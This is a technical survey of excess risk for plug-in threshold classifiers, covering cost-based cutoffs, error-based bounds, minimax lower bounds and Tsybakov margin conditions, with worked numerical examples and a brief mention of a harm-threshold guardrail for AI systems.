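# Excess risk of plug-in threshold classifiers under margin conditions

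## Estimated probabilities, cutoffs and the cost of a wrong decision

A plug-in classifier makes a yes-or-no decision by estimating the probability of an outcome and comparing the estimate with a fixed cutoff, as if it were the true probability. For example, a bank refuses a loan when the estimated chance of default is too high. Because estimates are inexact, the classifier will sometimes decide differently from one using the true probabilities, and the average extra loss from those differences is its excess risk. Statistical learning theory bounds the excess risk by the error in the estimates. The bounds become much tighter under a margin condition, which limits how often the true probability falls close to the cutoff. Some recent proposals in AI safety have the same form. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail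 that withholds an AI system's answer when the predicted harm exceeds a threshold.

### The setting

A case x is everything the model can see when the decision is made, such as a loan application or a set of weather readings. The outcome is either harm or no harm. The true probability of harm, η(x), can be thought of as the share of harmful outcomes among all cases that look exactly like x. The model estimates this probability as η̂(x), and the rule either allows the case or blocks it.

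The true probability η(x) depends on what x records. Two applicants with identical forms share one value of η, even if one of them is about to lose his job. A longer form that distinguished them would give each a different probability. We also observe only outcomes, not η(x) itself. Bengio and colleagues' model is designed to estimate a Bayesian posterior, the probability supported by a prior and a finite dataset, which they distinguish from the unknown distribution that generates the data. An estimate could match this posterior perfectly and still differ from η.

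### Where the cutoff comes from

Costs determine the cutoff. Suppose that blocking always costs b, while allowing costs nothing if no harm follows and L if harm does follow. In case x, allowing then costs η(x)·L on average and blocking costs b. Allowing is the cheaper choice when η(x)·L < b, that is, when

η(x) < c, where c = b/L.

With L = 100 and b = 1, the cutoff is 1%. At a true probability of 1%, both choices have an expected loss of 1, so either is optimal.

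Meteorologists know this as the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and lists ratios of cost to loss from applied studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are far below 1/2, so it is often sensible to protect against something that will probably not happen. Similarly, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

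Elkan also explains why blocking should cost the same whatever the truth is, at least for loans. A German credit dataset came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But a refusal leaves the bank in the same position whichever applicant it turned away, so the two refusals must have equal costs. Measured from the baseline of a repaid loan, a refusal costs the forgone profit of 1, and a default costs 6, the lost principal of 5 plus that profit. Both tables give the same cutoff, a default probability of 1/6, but the original table gives the wrong totals. A bank with one customer of each of the four kinds ends up 8 worse off than a bank with four repaid loans, while the original table puts the difference at 6. Either table gives the correct difference in cost between two rules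 applied to the same applicants.

Medical writers derive the cutoff differently. *Decision curve analysis revisited* divides the loss from treating a healthy person by the sum of that loss and the profit from treating a sick one. In the notation used here, the loss from a needless block is b and the profit from a needed one is L − b, so their sum is L and the cutoff is again b/L. The translation matters mainly when someone infers a ratio of harms from a cutoff. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a 5% cutoff for treatment implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. The ratio is 19 rather than 20 because it compares L − b with b. At a 1% cutoff, the ratio is 99.

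### What a wrong decision costs

The optimal rule, also called the Bayes rule, blocks when the true probability η(x) is at or above the cutoff c. The plug-in rule blocks when the estimate η̂(x) is at or above c. Ties aside, the two rules disagree only when c lies between η̂(x) and η(x).

When they do disagree, the extra cost is easy to find. Allowing costs η(x)·L on average, and blocking costs b, which equals c·L. Whichever of the two the plug-in rule wrongly picks, it loses the difference:

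cost of a wrong decision in case x = L·|η(x) − c|.

The estimate does not appear in this formula. It settles whether the rule goes wrong, and the true probability settles how much that costs.

A model estimates a probability of 0.9% for each of two cases, so a rule with a 1% cutoff allows both. The true probability is 1.1% in the first case and 30% in the second. Blocking either case would have an expected loss of 1. Allowing the first has an expected loss of 1.1, so the mistake adds 0.1. Allowing the second has an expected loss of 30, so the mistake adds 29. The second mistake adds 290 times as much loss as the first, even though the estimate and the wrong decision are the same in both cases.

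When the cutoff is low, only wrongly allowing a case can add a large amount to the expected loss. A needless block adds at most b (here 1), and it adds that much only when the probability of harm is zero. Wrongly allowing a case can add up to L − b (here 99).

The risk of a rule is its expected cost over all the cases it meets. Even the optimal rule has a positive risk, since it pays b for every block and some of the cases it allows will turn out badly. Excess risk is the part of a rule's risk that lies above this unavoidable level. Averaging the cost of a wrong decision over cases gives

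excess risk = L · E[ |η(X) − c| · 1{plug-in and optimal rule disagree at X} ],

where E averages over cases in proportion to how often they occur, and the factor 1{…} equals 1 where the rules disagree and 0 elsewhere. Kamalaruban and Williamson (2018), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification*, use the same identity with costs scaled so that a missed harm costs 1 − c and a needless block costs c. The factor L then drops out, and the excess risk is simply the average of |η − c| over the wrong decisions.

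Most of the classical theory treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, with a loss of 1 for either mistake and 0 for a correct decision, so the risk is the probability of error. Predicting label 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting label 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The better prediction therefore changes at η(x) = 1/2, and choosing the worse one adds |2η(x) − 1| to the risk at x. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, accordingly write excess risk as the average of |2η − 1|, counted as zero wherever the classifier agrees with the optimal rule. This is the general formula with b = 1 and L = 2, which explains the factor of 2 in many classical results. The worse prediction adds 0.1 when the true probability is 55% and 0.9 when it is 95%. In the case with a true probability of 30% and an estimate of 0.9%, the classifier still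 makes the better prediction at this cutoff, because both numbers are below 1/2.

A rule can also incur excess risk by using the wrong cutoff. In *Class-Weighted Classification*, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) study a classifier tuned to one set of costs but judged by another, and find a loss that more data cannot remove. If the costs call for a cutoff of 1% and the rule uses 2%, it wrongly allows every case with a true probability between the two, even with perfect estimates. Each such mistake adds at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the expected cost, so if one case in twenty lies in that range, the excess risk is at most 0.05 per case. The bound of Xu and colleagues is likewise the product of the distance between the two cutoffs, the share of cases between them and a factor for the size of the costs.

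### Three sizes of error

The theory uses three measures of the gap between the estimate η̂ and η. The average error is the mean gap, E|η̂(X) − η(X)|. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the mean squared gap, so it gives large gaps more weight. The uniform error is the largest gap over all cases, including rare ones. The average error never exceeds the root-mean-square error, a result that Györfi (2018) derives from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in *Nonparametric Decisions*, and neither exceeds the uniform error.

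They can differ greatly for the same model. The table shows a thousand invented cases, with L = 100, b = 1 and a cutoff of 1%.

| Number of cases | True probability | Estimate | Gap in percentage points | Optimal rule | Plug-in rule | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | allow | allow | 0 |
| 90 | 5% | 8% | 3 | block | block | 0 |
| 9 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.2 | block | allow | 0.1 |
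| 1 | 30% | 0.9% | 29.1 | block | allow | 29 |

The average error is 0.39 percentage points, the root-mean-square error 1.29 points and the uniform error 29.1 points. Judged by its average error alone, the model is good, and it is good for most purposes. Over the thousand cases, the optimal rule has an expected loss of 190 and the plug-in rule 219.9, compared with 1,000 for blocking everything and 579.9 for allowing everything. The plug-in rule's excess loss is 29.9, or about 0.03 per case, and a single case accounts for 29 of it.

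Over two thirds of the average error comes from the 90 cases that the model rates at 8% when the true probability is 5%. Those errors add no excess risk, because the rule blocks at both 8% and 5%. The model also doubles the true probability of the 900 safest cases, but the rule allows all of them at either value.

An estimate can have much larger errors than this without changing any decision. A cruder model could report 0% for every case with a true probability below 1% and 100% for all the others. On the same thousand cases, its average error would be 9.6 points, its root-mean-square error 30.1 and its uniform error 98.9. All three are far larger than the first model's, but the cruder model's excess risk at the 1% cutoff is zero. It would do badly at almost any other cutoff. If the costs called for blocking at 10%, for example, it would needlessly block the 99 cases with true probabilities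 of 5% or 1.1%.

Squared error is exactly related to excess risk only when the excess risk is averaged over every possible cutoff. In a single case, the plug-in rule makes the wrong decision at cutoffs between η̂(x) and η(x), and its loss at each is |η(x) − c| in the scaled costs of Kamalaruban and Williamson. Integrating this loss over the interval gives half of (η̂(x) − η(x))². The mean squared error is therefore twice the excess risk averaged uniformly over cutoffs from 0 to 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves a corresponding result for the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. It also shows that the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for probability models, weights each cutoff by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a cutoff of 1% and only 4 at 1/2. Half of the weight in the Brier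 score falls on cutoffs above 1/2, where none of the users in Richardson's list would ever act, so a good Brier score is rather weak evidence about a rule that blocks at 1%.

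## Before 1999: excess risk is at most twice the average error

At a single fixed cutoff, the size of the errors in the estimates limits the excess risk but does not determine it. The limit exists because a decision can be wrong only when the cutoff lies between the estimated probability and the true one.

### The basic inequality

When the plug-in rule and the optimal rule disagree in case x, the cutoff c lies between η̂(x) and η(x). The distance from η(x) to c therefore cannot exceed the distance from η(x) all the way to η̂(x):

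|η(x) − c| ≤ |η̂(x) − η(x)|.

A wrong decision in case x costs L·|η(x) − c|, and hence at most L·|η̂(x) − η(x)|. Where the rules agree there is no extra cost, and zero is also at most L·|η̂(x) − η(x)|. Averaging over all cases gives

excess risk ≤ L · E|η̂(X) − η(X)|.

In the classical setting the cutoff is 1/2 and L = 2, so the excess risk is at most twice the average error. An average error of 1 percentage point raises the probability of misclassification by at most 2 points. The bound also holds for the root-mean-square error, which is never smaller than the average error.

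Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi state the classical version of this bound as Theorem 2.2 of *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), the standard textbook of the period. They call it well known and cite versions going back to Van Ryzin in 1966. In *On the rate of convergence of local averaging plug-in classification rules* (2006), Kohler and Krzyżak call it a "rather trivial bound" but say it was long a main tool of the field.

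The bound can be very loose. For the thousand invented cases of the previous section, the average error of 0.39 percentage points gives a ceiling of 0.391 per case, about 13 times the actual excess risk of 0.030. Allowing every case would have an excess risk of 0.390, so the bound does not show that the model is better than no model. Nearly all the slack comes from errors in cases where the two rules agree. If we count only the errors in the ten cases with wrong decisions, the ceiling falls to 0.031.

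Papers from 2026 still use the inequality. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) proves it for AI agents that use a skill on a task only if the predicted gain exceeds a cutoff. The paper also shows that a single decision is correct if the estimate is within B of the true gain and the true gain is more than B away from the cutoff. No bound is necessary when the true probabilities are available. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) calculates the excess loss directly, by comparing a model's decisions with those of an oracle that applies the same cutoff to the true probability of a hazard. Executing an action incurs a loss equal to that probability and rejecting it incurs a constant loss τ, which is the loss model used here with L = 1 and b = τ.

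With more than two classes, the plug-in rule picks the class with the highest estimated probability. If it picks A when B is the most probable, the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least the difference between their true probabilities. The excess risk is therefore at most the average error summed over the classes, as Györfi notes. With two classes, the two errors are equal in size, so the sum is again twice the average error. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) has a bound twice as large, because its proof bounds the errors on A and B each by the whole sum.

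### Why the factor cannot be smaller

Suppose that every case has a true probability of 55% and the model rates every case at 49.9%. The plug-in rule always predicts label 0 and is wrong 55% of the time, while the optimal rule is wrong 45% of the time. The excess risk is therefore 0.10, just under the bound of 0.102, which is twice the average error of 0.051. More generally, if η = 1/2 + δ everywhere and the estimate is just below 1/2, the excess risk is 2δ and the average error is barely more than δ, so the excess risk can be as close as we like to twice the average error. The same construction around any other cutoff gives an excess risk of L·δ. Because the error is the same in every case, the root-mean-square error and the uniform error are also barely more than δ, so a bound using either one needs the same factor.

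The example also rules out a bound proportional to the mean squared error. That error is about δ², so the excess risk is 2/δ times as large, which is 40 times at δ = 0.05, 400 times at δ = 0.005, and grows without limit as δ shrinks. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) proves that no such bound holds for any loss that puts only a finite weight on cutoffs near the one in use, as both squared error and logarithmic loss do. At a fixed cutoff, its guarantee uses the square root of the loss, which is much weaker when the loss is small. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 has a square root of 0.01.

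### One distribution, more and more data

In the tight example, every case lies close to the cutoff and every error crosses it. For a fixed distribution, this cannot remain true as a model learns from more data. If the root-mean-square error tends to zero as the data grow, the basic inequality implies that the excess risk does too. Devroye and colleagues use this fact to prove a theorem of Stone from 1977. One consequence is that a majority vote among the k nearest training cases approaches the optimal rule for every distribution, as long as k grows without limit but more slowly than the data. Under the same condition on the root-mean-square error, their Theorem 6.5 shows that the excess risk becomes negligible even relative to that error.

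To prove this, they pick a small distance ε and separate the cases by whether η lies within ε of 1/2. Outside that band, a wrong decision requires an error larger than ε, and such errors become rare as the estimate improves. Inside the band, wrong decisions may stay common, but the band holds few cases when ε is small. (Exact ties cost nothing and do not count.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

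excess risk / root-mean-square error ≤ 2·(√P(inside the band) + √P(outside it and wrong)).

More data drive the last term to zero for any ε, and ε can then be as small as we like.

The theorem does not hold if the average error replaces the root-mean-square error. Suppose η is 60% everywhere and the estimate is exact except on a share s of the cases, where it is just below 50%. The excess risk is 0.2·s and the average error is 0.1·s, so their ratio stays at 2 however small s becomes. The root-mean-square error is 0.1·√s, which shrinks more slowly, so the ratio of excess risk to root-mean-square error is 2·√s.

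Some classifiers become optimal even though their probability estimates never become accurate. Devroye and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always labeled 1 and the other always labeled 0. The classifier estimates the probability of label 1 by averaging all past labels, with weights that decrease with distance. If the two kinds lie one unit apart and the weights follow a standard normal curve, the estimates settle at about 62% and 38%, while the true probabilities are 100% and 0%. The classifier's probability of error goes to zero, but the basic inequality never gives an upper bound below 0.76 on its excess risk. The textbook therefore calls such bounds "almost useless" for studying how fast classifiers learn. Theorem 6.5 does not give a rate either, because its ratio can approach zero arbitrarily slowly.

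### Learning rates for a smooth η

No classifier can guarantee any rate of convergence for all distributions. If there are a million equally common kinds of case, each with a fixed label and no pattern among the labels, ten thousand training examples reveal at most 1% of the labels, and a rule can only guess the rest. For every rule, some assignment of labels makes it wrong at least 49.5% of the time on average, while the optimal rule makes no errors. Devroye and colleagues prove a stronger result: for any sequence of classifiers and any chosen slowly falling error rate, a single distribution keeps the classifiers' error above that rate at every sample size.

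To get a rate we need to assume that similar cases have similar probabilities. For β up to 1, a function η is β-smooth if

|η(x) − η(z)| ≤ C·‖x − z‖^β

for all cases x and z, where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between them. With β = 1, the probability changes by at most C times the distance. Larger values of β mean, roughly, that η has β continuous derivatives.

Now estimate η(x) by the share of harmful outcomes among the training cases within a distance h of x. This estimate has two sources of error. The neighbours' true probabilities can differ from η(x) by up to C·h^β. There is also chance: a share based on m outcomes is typically off by about 1/√m, and if n training cases spread evenly over d dimensions, m is about n·h^d. A wider neighbourhood reduces the chance error but admits less similar cases. The two errors balance when h^β is about 1/√(n·h^d), which gives

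h ≈ n^(−1/(2β+d)) and an error of about n^(−β/(2β+d)).

For β above 1, the estimator has to fit a polynomial to the neighbouring outcomes instead of taking their simple share. Kohler and Krzyżak credit Stone (1982) with the rate for the root-mean-square error. By the basic inequality, the excess risk of the plug-in rule falls at least as fast as this error.

| Smoothness β | Dimensions d | Rate | Increase in data that halves the bound |
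|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2 | 1 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 1 | 10 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| 2 | 10 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |

With ten dimensions and β = 1, a million examples give n^(−1/12) ≈ 0.32, ignoring constants. An excess risk of 0.32 is close to useless, since random guessing has an excess risk of at most 0.5. More smoothness improves the rate, but it is always slower than n^(−1/2).

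### Yang's lower bound

Although the basic inequality is often loose, these rates cannot be improved in the worst case for many classes of functions, including the usual smoothness classes. Yang (1999), in *Minimax Nonparametric Classification*, showed that for these classes the best possible worst-case excess risk falls at the same rate as the best possible worst-case root-mean-square error. The result covers every classifier, whether or not it estimates probabilities.

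The proof builds functions that stay close to 1/2, with many small bumps that can each point up or down. Classifying well requires finding the direction of each bump. In a simplified version with β = 1, one dimension and a million examples, the line is split into 100 cells with 10,000 examples each, and the true probability in each cell is either 50.25% or 49.75%. The observed share in a cell has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, twice the height of a bump. Even the best rule will get about 31% of the cells wrong, and each mistake raises the error rate within that cell by 0.005, so the excess risk is about 0.0015.

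With eight times as much data, the adversary uses 200 cells and makes the bumps half as high. Each cell has 40,000 examples and a standard error of 0.25 points, which is again twice the height of a bump. The best rule still gets 31% of the cells wrong, and the excess risk has only halved, which matches the n^(−1/3) rate.

Yang called the result somewhat surprising in view of Theorem 6.5, but the two are consistent. In the textbook theorem, the distribution stays fixed as the data grow, so any given bump eventually becomes easy to detect. In Yang's construction, the bumps shrink as the data grow. For each function, the excess risk eventually becomes small relative to the root-mean-square error, but the amount of data this takes has no upper bound over the class. Someone who has a fixed amount of data and knows only that η is smooth therefore cannot rule out functions for which the excess risk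 is still relatively large. However, few real problems are likely to have η within a fraction of a point of the cutoff everywhere.

### Picking the rule with the fewest errors

Empirical risk minimisation, the main alternative to the plug-in approach, does not estimate probabilities. It starts from a class of candidate rules, such as all straight lines that divide the cases in two, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

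With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 95%, every candidate's training error rate is within 2.3 percentage points of its true error rate. The training error of the chosen rule, the one with the lowest training error, may be up to 2.3 points too low, and the best candidate's may be up to 2.3 points too high, so the chosen rule's true error rate is at most 4.6 points above the best candidate's. The 2.3-point bound shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. For infinite classes, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of candidates with a measure of how many different ways the class can label a sample. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, applied their inequalities to choosing among rules by their errors on a separate test set, with bounds that hold for every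 distribution.

These guarantees compare the chosen rule with the best candidate, which may be far worse than the optimal rule. To bound the excess risk, we must also assume that the region where the optimal rule predicts label 1 belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Audibert and Tsybakov report that, under this assumption, empirical risk minimisation achieves a rate of n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. With a million examples, this rate is 0.001, compared with 0.32 for the plug-in rule when β = 1 and d = 10. Yang's lower bound seemed to show that plug-in rules are worse than empirical risk minimisation, because the plug-in rate is slower than n^(−1/2) however large the smoothness β is.

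Audibert and Tsybakov call this comparison "not quite legitimate", although others had often used it as an argument against plug-in rules. Yang's bound also applies to empirical risk minimisation, which therefore cannot achieve n^(−1/2) either if all we know is that η is smooth. It reaches that rate under a different assumption, about the shape of the region where η is at least 1/2. For example, if η jumps erratically between 60% and 90% on one side of a straight line and between 10% and 40% on the other, the region has a simple shape but η is not smooth. Yang's bumpy functions are smooth, but the region they produce consists of many scattered pieces.

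Yang gives an example in which the shape of the region where η exceeds 1/2 determines whether classification is easier than estimating η. If x is a single number and η never decreases in x, then η crosses 1/2 at most once, and a rule only needs to locate the crossing. Empirical risk minimisation does this at the rate n^(−1/2), while η itself can be estimated only at n^(−1/3). Functions of bounded variation, which may go up and down as long as their total movement stays below a limit, are just as hard to estimate. But they can cross 1/2 many times, and their best classification rate is also n^(−1/3).

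Plug-in rules can likewise achieve n^(−1/2) under a stronger assumption about η. *Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) studies targets that can be described by a fixed number r of coefficients and do not change under known symmetries, such as rotations of an image. The symmetries leave only r₀ of the coefficients free. Training on copies of the data transformed by m randomly chosen symmetries gives a mean squared error of the order of r₀/n + r/(n·m). By the basic inequality, the excess risk is then at most of the order of the square root of this error. With r = 1,000, r₀ = 10 and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.1 without the copies and 0.014 with m = 100, again ignoring constants. For fixed r, it falls like n^(−1/2), as for empirical risk minimisation. Audibert and Tsybakov refuted the general belief that plug-in rules are inferior, using an assumption about how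 often η is close to 1/2.

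## 1999 to 2004: limits on how many cases lie near the cutoff

Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) introduced this assumption in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis* while studying how fast a classifier can approach the optimal rule. For simple classes of rules, the known bound on the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation fell roughly like 1/n when labels had no noise, so that η was always 0 or 1. The worst-case bound for noisy labels was only n^(−1/2). With a million examples, the first bound is a thousand times smaller, ignoring constants.

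The difference depends on how close the label probabilities are to 1/2, not just on whether the labels are noisy. If one label has a true probability of 75%, about a dozen examples put its observed share two standard errors above 1/2. At 50.1%, this takes a million examples. Massart and Nédélec later pointed out in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (2006) that the slow rate comes from distributions in which η can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

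Mammen and Tsybakov used samples from two populations with densities f and g to estimate the region where f is larger. They assumed that this region has a smooth boundary, without assuming that f and g are smooth, and they limited the size of the set where f and g nearly agree. In 1983, Marron had averaged the excess risk over all prior probabilities of the two populations and found the same rates as for the mean squared error in density estimation. This fits the earlier result that squared error measures excess risk averaged over cutoffs, because changing the priors moves the cutoff. At one fixed cutoff, the rate also depends on how many cases lie near it. In *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (2004), Tsybakov restated the limit on near agreement in terms of η and called it the margin assumption.

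### The condition

For a cutoff c, the margin condition with exponent α and constant C₀ is

P(0 < |η(X) − c| ≤ t) ≤ C₀·t^α for every t > 0.

The left side is the share of cases whose true probability is within t of the cutoff but not equal to it. The exponent α determines how quickly the upper limit on this share shrinks as t decreases, and C₀ scales that limit. With α = 1 and C₀ = 2.5, at most 2.5% of cases lie within one percentage point of the cutoff, and at most 0.25% within a tenth of a point. With α = 2, making t ten times smaller makes the limit a hundred times smaller.

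The right side equals (t/t₀)^α, where t₀ = C₀^(−1/α). The bound reaches 100% at t₀ and holds trivially for larger t. In the example with C₀ = 2.5, t₀ is 40 points. The early papers required the inequality only for small t, but a larger C₀ extends it to every t because a share cannot exceed 1.

At α = 0 the condition holds for every distribution, with C₀ = 1. As α grows with t₀ fixed, the bound (t/t₀)^α goes to zero for every t below t₀. The strong margin condition, α = ∞, therefore means that no cases other than ties lie closer to the cutoff than t₀.

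Tsybakov's 2004 version counts exact ties, where η is 1/2, as near the cutoff, while Audibert and Tsybakov leave them out but still count a case at 50.01%. Suppose that 30% of cases are exact ties and that η is 10% or 90% in the rest. If ties count, the condition fails for every α above zero, because 30% of cases lie within any positive distance of 1/2. If ties are left out, the strong margin condition holds. Leaving them out is right for the excess risk of a given rule, because ties add nothing to it.

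Mammen and Tsybakov assumed equal priors but noted that their results carry over to unequal ones, which amounts to using a different cutoff. When the cutoff is low, even very safe cases lie close to it. If c is 1%, every case with a true probability below c is within one point of the cutoff, so the constant must be at least the share of such cases divided by c^α. In the thousand invented cases from the first section, 909 lie within 0.9 points of the 1% cutoff, so with α = 1 the constant has to be 101. Yet no case is closer than 0.1 points, so the strong margin condition also holds. Any finite list of cases satisfies that condition for some distance, which may be tiny, so for a finite population the exponent means little without the constant.

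### Exponents for common shapes

The exponent α depends on how η behaves near the cutoff. Suppose cases are spread evenly over x from −1 to 1 and η(x) = 0.5 + 0.4·x, so the probability rises from 10% to 90%. Then η is within t of 1/2 when |x| ≤ t/0.4, which covers a share 2.5·t of the cases, so α = 1 and C₀ = 2.5. Halving the slope doubles C₀ but leaves α at 1.

If the probability flattens out as it crosses the cutoff, more cases lie near the cutoff. With η(x) = 0.5 + 0.4·x³, the cases within t of the cutoff are those with |x| ≤ (t/0.4)^(1/3), so α = 1/3. In general, a crossing of order k gives α = 1/k. In Mammen and Tsybakov's version, α = 1/(r + 1) if the first r derivatives vanish at the boundary and those of the next order do not all vanish. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90%, no cases lie in between, so α = ∞.

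The probability may also touch the cutoff at a single point without crossing it. For example, suppose cases are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, with η(x) = 0.5 + 0.4·‖x‖². The cases within t of 1/2 form a smaller ball of radius √(t/0.4), which contains a fraction (t/0.4)^(d/2) of all cases, so the exponent is d/2.

| How η meets the cutoff of 1/2 | Exponent α | Share within 10 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.1 points |
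|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat crossing of order 3 | 1/3 | 63% | 29% | 14% |
| Quadratic touch, 1 dimension | 1/2 | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Steady crossing | 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Quadratic touch, 10 dimensions | 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Jump from 10% to 90% | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More dimensions raise the exponent α only when the probability touches the cutoff without crossing it. If the probability crosses the cutoff at a steady rate in ten dimensions, it does so along a whole surface. The band around that surface where the probability is within t of the cutoff has a width proportional to t, so α is still 1. A rule that allows some cases and blocks others usually has such a surface, so α = 1 is a natural default for smooth problems.

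Logistic regression, in which the log-odds of label 1 are a linear function of the features, shows how much weaker the margin condition is than the strong condition. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) explain in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* that the margin condition requires only that the log-odds are rarely near zero, while the strong condition requires them to stay away from zero altogether. With normally distributed features, the model satisfies the margin condition with α = 1 but violates the strong condition.

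Most papers assume the condition, but it can sometimes be derived from a model. In *Fast rates for the classification of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck paths*, Meng and Reiß (2026) classify random paths from two groups that differ in their drift, which is how strongly a path is pulled towards zero or pushed away from it. When the drifts are constant and both groups are equally common, the exponent is 1 and the constant grows like one over the difference between the drifts. As the groups become more alike, all the probabilities approach 1/2, so no single constant works for every difference, whatever the positive exponent. Meng and Reiß also warn that the exponent of 1 can fail when the groups are not equally common, because the decision then changes at a different value of the likelihood ratio. An exponent established at a cutoff of 1/2 therefore may not hold at a cutoff of 1%.

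### From excess risk to the share of wrong decisions

Without a margin condition, a rule with a tiny excess risk can be wrong about every case, as when η is 50.05% everywhere and the rule always predicts label 0. The margin condition rules this out. Let W be the share of cases that a rule decides wrongly, ties aside, and choose any distance t. At most C₀·t^α of the cases lie within t of the cutoff. The wrong decisions farther away therefore make up a share of at least W − C₀·t^α, and each of them costs more than L·t. Hence

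excess risk ≥ L·t·(W − C₀·t^α).

The right side is largest when C₀·t^α = W/(1 + α). Inserting this value of t and solving for W gives

W ≤ K·(excess risk / L)^(α/(1+α)),

where K depends only on α and C₀. This is Tsybakov's argument, and for α = 1 it gives K = 2·√C₀.

Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, prove the inequality by adding up the costs over all distances instead of using a single t. This gives a smaller constant, which is √(2·C₀) for α = 1. In the steady crossing above, with C₀ = 2.5 and L = 2, a rule with an excess risk of 0.001 can be wrong about at most 5% of cases, while Tsybakov's constant gives 7.1%. A rule that errs on exactly the cases within two points of the cutoff reaches the 5% limit, since it has an error share of 5% and an average cost of 0.02 per error.

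The converse also holds, so the two forms are equivalent. Suppose the bound on W holds for every rule, and consider the rule that is wrong exactly where η lies within t of the cutoff. Its excess risk is at most L·t·W. Inserting this into the bound gives W ≤ K^(1+α)·t^α, which is the margin condition with constant K^(1+α).

Papers write the exponent differently. Tsybakov uses κ = (1 + α)/α, and Hanneke and colleagues use the letter α for what is α/(1 + α) here. A steady crossing, which has α = 1 here, therefore has an exponent of 2 in Tsybakov's notation and 1/2 in that of Hanneke and colleagues.

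The proof uses the margin condition only for near-cutoff cases that the rule gets wrong, so Mohri and Zhong propose a weaker condition that limits only those cases, for each candidate rule. In their example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = 1/2 + s·x^β, so the margin exponent is 1/β, which is close to zero when β is large. But if the only candidate is the rule that always predicts label 1, the weaker condition holds trivially because that rule makes no wrong decisions. A class containing only the optimal rule is an extreme case, but the general idea is reasonable because cases near the cutoff add no excess risk if every candidate decides them correctly.

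### Why learning becomes faster

Empirical risk minimisation compares error counts, and the margin condition makes these comparisons less noisy. In a problem without exact ties, let W be the probability that a candidate rule disagrees with the optimal rule. A training example changes the difference between their error counts by 1, up or down, if the rules disagree on it, and leaves it unchanged if they agree, because both are then right or both wrong. The variance per example is therefore at most W, and the standard error of the difference in error rates over n training examples is at most √(W/n).

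With 10,000 examples and no margin condition, W can be as large as 1 and the standard error as large as 0.01, so a candidate with an excess risk of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from the optimal rule. In the steady crossing, the same candidate disagrees with the optimal rule on at most 16% of cases, so the standard error is at most 0.004 and the difference is at least 2.5 standard errors. Better candidates are also easier to compare, because W shrinks as their excess risk falls.

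The rate follows from asking when the excess risk e is about as large as its standard error. Setting e = √(W/n) and W = e^(α/(1+α)), without constants, gives

e = n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

The rate n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) is n^(−1/2) for α = 0, n^(−2/3) for α = 1 and 1/n for α = ∞. *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption* (Lecué, 2007) proves a precise version for choosing among M fixed rules. If the optimal rule is one of them, the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is at most of the order of (log M / n)^((1+α)/(2+α)), and no method has a better worst-case rate. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this expression is 0.026 for α = 0 and 0.008 for α = 1. These numbers only compare rates, because the constant in Lecué's upper bound is more than 17,000 times the constant in the equivalent form of the margin condition, and the bound therefore guarantees nothing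 at this sample size.

The fast rate also requires at least one of the M rules to have a small excess risk. If the best of them has excess risk e*, Lecué's bound has an extra term of order √(e*^(α/(1+α))·log M / n). For a fixed e* above zero, this term falls only like n^(−1/2), whatever the value of α. A margin condition does not help much when every candidate is clearly worse than the optimal rule, because the candidates can then disagree with the optimal rule on many cases.

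For infinite classes, the rate depends on how rich the class is. Mammen and Tsybakov measure this by a number ρ: to approximate every region in the class to within δ, one needs a list of regions whose length has a logarithm of the order of δ^(−ρ). For regions in d dimensions whose boundary has γ derivatives, ρ = (d − 1)/γ. When ρ is below 1, the excess risk falls like

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)).

For convex regions in a square, ρ = 1/2, and with α = 1 the rate is n^(−4/7). Halving the excess risk then takes about 3.4 times as much data, compared with 4 times at n^(−1/2). For regions with a monotone boundary, ρ = 1 and the rate is n^(−1/2) for every α, so the margin condition does not improve it. Mammen and Tsybakov proved that these rates are the best possible for both kinds of region.

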